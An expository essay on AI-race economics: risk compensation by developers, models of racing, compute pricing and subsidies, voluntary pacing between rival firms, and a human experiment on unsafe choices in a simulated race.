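In Gan's compute model, the regulator sets a laboratory's shares and the laboratory complies. Real developers choose their own pace, and may choose a faster one once alignment researchers have made AI safer. Alignment work can therefore speed up capabilities even if it contains no capability research.

Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Several later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence for it is strong in stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster makes a driver much more likely to win.

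### One developer without rivals

Suppose people outside a laboratory do an amount $S$ of safety work, and the laboratory then chooses its level of capability $C$. Humanity survives with probability $S/(S+C)$. The laboratory values the outcome at $\sqrt C$ if humanity survives and at zero if it doesn't, so it maximises

$$\frac{S}{S+C}\,\sqrt{C}.$$

One more unit of capability $C$ raises the payoff by a proportion $1/(2C)$ and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion $1/(S+C)$, where $S$ is safety work. These are equal when $C=S$, so the laboratory chooses that level and humanity survives with a probability of one half. If $S$ doubles from 10 to 20, the laboratory doubles $C$ as well, and the probability stays at 50 percent. If $C$ had stayed at 10, the probability would have risen to 67 percent.

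This safety work would pass Gooen and Shovelain's test, because its leakage ratio is zero. But the laboratory adds a unit of capability for every unit of safety, just as if the project had leaked that capability.

The result also depends on how much the laboratory values having no AI. Suppose this value is $k$, so the laboratory's payoff is $k+\sqrt C$ without a catastrophe and still zero with one. The table shows the probability of survival.

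| Safety work $S$ | Having no AI is better than catastrophe ($k=1$) | Equally bad ($k=0$) | Worse ($k=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 15 | 62.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

Most people would put themselves in the column where $k=1$, where safety work backfires. Aviation may have gone through such a stage. If aircraft still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and crashes would kill fewer people than they do now. At first, making aircraft safer led to more deaths because more people flew. Later improvements saved lives because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

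Safety work helps in the same way once a laboratory can't usefully increase capability any further, so a cap on capability makes alignment research more valuable. If $k$ is zero and $C$ can't exceed 10, survival stays at 50 percent until $S$ reaches 10, then rises to 67 percent at $S=20$ and 80 percent at $S=40$. The cap could be technical, commercial or imposed by a regulator.

A developer that isn't holding back for safety reasons has no restraint to relax in response to extra safety work, so it won't compensate. Much of the industry may be in this position today, although OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August suggests that safety concerns sometimes hold developers back. Compensation also takes time, and until the developer responds, the extra safety work reduces risk with nothing to offset it.

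Finally, some safety work corrects a developer's beliefs. If a laboratory believes $S$ is twice its true value, it chooses $C=2S$, and humanity survives with probability one third. An evaluation that reveals the true risk would raise that probability to one half without making any system safer.

### Why rivals cut safety

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build transformative AI. Safety precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the winner's precautions determine the probability of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team is tempted to cut safety to improve its chances of winning, which encourages the others to do the same.

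Suppose there are two teams, and each knows that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at $1-e$, so $e$ measures their enmity. If the leader chooses a probability $s$ of avoiding disaster, the follower can overtake it by accepting a probability just below $s-\Delta$. This is worthwhile if $s-\Delta$ exceeds $(1-e)s$, so the safest choice that keeps the leader in front is

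$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader accepts a 50 percent risk of disaster. A windfall clause, under which developers promise to share extraordinary profits, would reduce the enmity. At 0.3, the leader could afford complete safety.

### Compute prices and subsidies

Governments and cloud providers can influence a race through the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a firm uses $X_p$ for performance and $X_s$ for safety, then

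$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance $p$. Its safety $s$ is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so $s=3$ means a 75 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high value means a large safety tax.

Cheaper compute lets firms buy more for both purposes. Doubling both amounts multiplies $s$ by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, this raises $s$ by 19 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5 but lowers it by 29 percent when $\theta$ is 2. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager find that, for identical firms, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. They checked their results by solving the model for many combinations of values and found strong patterns, but they have no general proof.

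The same equations show what happens when researchers find cheaper safety methods, which raise $A$. Take two identical firms that lose only the prize in a disaster, and let $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\theta=1$. At the equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own spending, safety satisfies

$$s^2(s-1) = 2A^2.$$

If $A$ is 3, each firm spends half its compute on safety, and there is a 56 percent chance that neither causes a disaster. Doubling $A$ would raise that chance to 73 percent if the firms still spent half their compute on safety. But they cut that share to 36 percent, so the chance rises only to 67 percent, and more than a third of the improvement is lost.

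Subsidies to particular firms have even less predictable effects. Giving one firm very cheap compute can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals fall far behind and it no longer needs to skimp on safety. This assumes that firms value performance only as a way to win. A modest subsidy can increase risk, because the other firms cut safety to keep up. When $\theta$ is high, a subsidy that halves one firm's compute price is safer if it goes to the more productive firm, but giving no subsidy is safer still.

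Subsidising the more cautious firm can also backfire. It is the right firm to subsidise if its rival believes safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the firms differ only moderately, the subsidy may do more harm by frightening the rival into taking risks. In his summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that general price changes aren't especially promising, but he thinks discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

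### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects the way they divide resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

A simpler contest shows why. Suppose each of $N$ equal firms puts a share $f$ of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is proportional to $f$, and its AI is safe with probability $1-f$. If firms care only about winning safely, they choose

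$$f = \frac{N-1}{2N-1}.$$

A single firm puts all its resources into safety. When there are two firms, each puts a third of its resources into speed, and when there are ten, each puts in 47 percent. With more rivals, a firm has more to gain by overtaking the rest, while the risk it adds to its own system is the same.

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, firms also race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though each expects that reaching AGI would hurt it more than help it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as they can.

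More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra compute can make AGI safer because firms use part of it for safety. Limiting compute in an industry with few firms would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous when it arrives.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also lead firms to delay releasing AI so they can learn from their rivals' experience. They expect a race to the bottom when moving first brings a large advantage, and they expect it more often when firms use similar technology. Waiting makes sense for risks that a rival's release would reveal, but a firm can't learn from a catastrophe that also destroys it.

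### When firms pause without being told to

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms would ever slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While either firm is above the threshold, both face a hazard $\lambda$ of a disaster that ends their profits for good; otherwise there is no danger.

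Until then, firm $i$ earns $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate $\beta$.

Suppose the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They can race, or they can keep pace with safety. Slowing from 1 to $g$ costs a firm $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets back $(1-g)\beta$. This gives three cases:

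| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | race |
| Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | keep pace with safety |

In one example, capability is measured in years of racing, $g$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the annual discount rate is 0.3. The firms race if the hazard is below 10 percent a year and keep pace with safety if it is above 30 percent. At 20 percent, keeping pace is worth 5 years of current profits to each firm and racing is worth 3.3, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race as well.

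In the middle range, each firm can enforce restraint by threatening to race forever if the other starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is possible whenever both firms prefer it to a permanent race. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it.

Firms find it harder to hold back once they have passed the threshold. With a 20 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms above it will pause only if safety can catch up within about 1.6 years, and will otherwise race. Alignment research that closes part of the gap could make a pause worthwhile.

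*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that shared risk doesn't slow the race. In its model, a catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever reaches AGI first, so the harm cancels out of each side's decision. The paper differs from Fudenberg and Koh's model on whether one developer's restraint changes the odds of catastrophe. In theirs, a leader that waits averts danger, and a rival that catches up then has its own reason to stop.

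### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Raising the safety threshold faster and making AI less dangerous above it have opposite effects on the firms' incentives. In the example, a hazard of 35 percent a year keeps both firms at the threshold, where AI is safe. If researchers then find a safeguard that cuts the hazard to 8 percent, extreme risk compensation follows: both firms race, and the risk of disaster over ten years rises from zero to 55 percent.

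Faster safety progress does favour restraint, because firms lose less growth by staying at the threshold. But it may never rule out a race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by $\kappa$ for each unit of distance above the threshold. With the other values unchanged, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety progress $g$ | Keeping pace with safety is possible if $\kappa$ is at least | Racing is possible if $\kappa$ is at most |
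|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| Almost 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If $\kappa$ is 0.05, the firms race when safety advances at half their top speed. When it advances at nine tenths of their top speed, they could keep pace with it, but they might still race. Both outcomes remain possible however close $g$ gets to 1. When safety advances faster, the firms gain less by racing, but racing is also less dangerous because they pull away from the threshold more slowly.

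The extra safety research is still worth having, because raising $g$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the ten-year risk of disaster from 71 to 22 percent even if the firms go on racing. However, the firms would need some way to agree on restraint to avoid the remaining risk. The model can't be used to work out how they should divide their own budgets, because safety progress in the model comes from outside the firms.

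### Capabilities that rivals can't see

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay, during which a firm's new capability earns no profit, creates no hazard and stays hidden from its rival. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead before its rival can respond, so long delays make restraint harder to sustain.

With the constant hazard and the numbers used earlier, the firms can still keep pace with safety if the delay is no longer than about six months for a hazard of 12 percent a year, 1.3 years for 15 percent, and 2.9 years for 20 percent. The arrangement holds at any delay if the hazard is above 30 percent, but isn't possible even with complete openness if the hazard is below 10 percent.

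Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside companies and reporting what they find. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The teams in their model choose once and can't respond later, so information only helps them judge how much safety to sacrifice. Openness is more useful when firms can reward restraint and punish its absence.

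### How much of the race is about winning

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts three competing laboratories into his takeoff model. Each chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research and devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

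Gan calculates how much hazard an extra month of delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. With $N$ laboratories, a monthly discount rate $r$, a prize share $\pi$ and a contest sensitivity $\kappa$ (here the advantage of arriving a month earlier), the answer is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi = 0.75\%+7.5\% \approx 8.3\%.$$

Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 arise because the laboratories are competing for the prize. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the laboratories would accept the delay for 0.25 percent.

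| Incentives | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 39 percent if the laboratories already take into account all the risk they create. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. The two incentives reinforce each other, so the share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on which incentive is removed first.

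Gan also didn't measure the value of winning. He assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research and chose the contest sensitivity that produces this result, so any other reason for haste gets counted as rivalry. If laboratories think the risk is 25 percent, much less rivalry is needed to explain the same behaviour, and the figure of 8.3 percent a month drops to 1.7 percent. If their leaders simply disagree with Gan about the danger, evidence about risk might slow them more than a smaller prize would.

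Gan's results support the finding that fragmentation is dangerous. When there are two laboratories, they put 11 percent of their compute into capability research. With three, the share rises to 50 percent, and with four it reaches 95 percent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that total hazard at a given research share stays the same as more laboratories enter. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed hazard, research shares may fall as more enter, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

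### An experiment with 172 pairs of people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a simplified AI race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 points but risked losing everything. This risk grew with the fraction of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

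Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe and the maximum risk was 90 percent, they could expect about 7. But in a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player could secure the lead with a single Unsafe turn and raise their expected score to about 99.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and people's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analysis, they found that an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 percent. Players who were ahead also seemed to play more safely, but this result barely reached statistical significance and disappeared in one version of the analysis.

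Participants' responses to their opponents fit the idea that restraint depends on what each side expects of the other. But the experiment doesn't test whether shared danger can produce restraint, because an unsafe player risked only their own winnings. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show how much effect competition itself had. A company with lawyers, investors and months to decide may also behave quite differently from the participants.

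Language models are not a good substitute for companies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven models, which chose Unsafe in 17 to 83 percent of the first five rounds, depending on the model, compared with 56 percent for people. A separate check of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could update the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, so its choices are weak evidence about strategy.

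Public statements by AI companies are also hard to interpret. Fudenberg and Koh note that the leaders of several rival companies supported Amodei's call for pacing soon after he made it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies caught in a race would want a rule that slowed everyone. But established companies would also welcome a rule that kept out new competitors. Better evidence would be whether laboratories change how they divide research between capabilities and alignment when a rival slows down or a new safeguard appears.

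### Research, subsidies and agreements

Gan's model allows a rough comparison between better safety methods and limits on speed. In the model, laboratories can respond freely except where a rule binds them.

| Change | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research becomes 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Every laboratory raises safety from 5% to 25% of compute | 75% | 54% |
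| One laboratory almost stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All follow the best common share that delays the takeoff by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |

If the laboratories kept their old pace, the more productive safety research would reduce the risk to 63 percent. Instead, they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of the reduction. For larger improvements in safety research, the speedup cancels up to a third, close to the loss in the worked version of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model. A funder who expects laboratories to respond this way should discount the benefit of a safety method accordingly, but the method would still be worth paying for.

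The discount should be larger for safeguards that mainly make it tolerable to advance AI beyond what people understand, and smaller for work that improves that understanding. Evaluations that correct overconfidence may need no discount. Subsidies are most useful when developers must meet safety conditions to receive them, because if cheap compute comes without conditions, they can use it just to develop AI faster.

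Requiring more safety spending doesn't remove the incentive to race. If safety takes 25 percent of compute and a common rule also governs speed, the risk in Gan's model is 4 percent instead of 54 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires audits but says nothing about speed, so Gan expects it to lower risk without slowing the race.

In Gan's model, an alternative to a speed limit is for every laboratory to publish all its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would publish late or keep some results private, and foreign developers would read whatever they released.

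Whether an agreement needs legal force depends on how well developers can monitor each other. In Gan's model, laboratories choose a constant share once, so a voluntary pledge fails because each can gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so they can sustain restraint without a regulator if the danger is high enough and they detect the change soon enough. A voluntary agreement would therefore need outsiders to report on developers' internal AI models soon enough for rivals to respond. If outsiders can't do this, a government would have to enforce the agreement.
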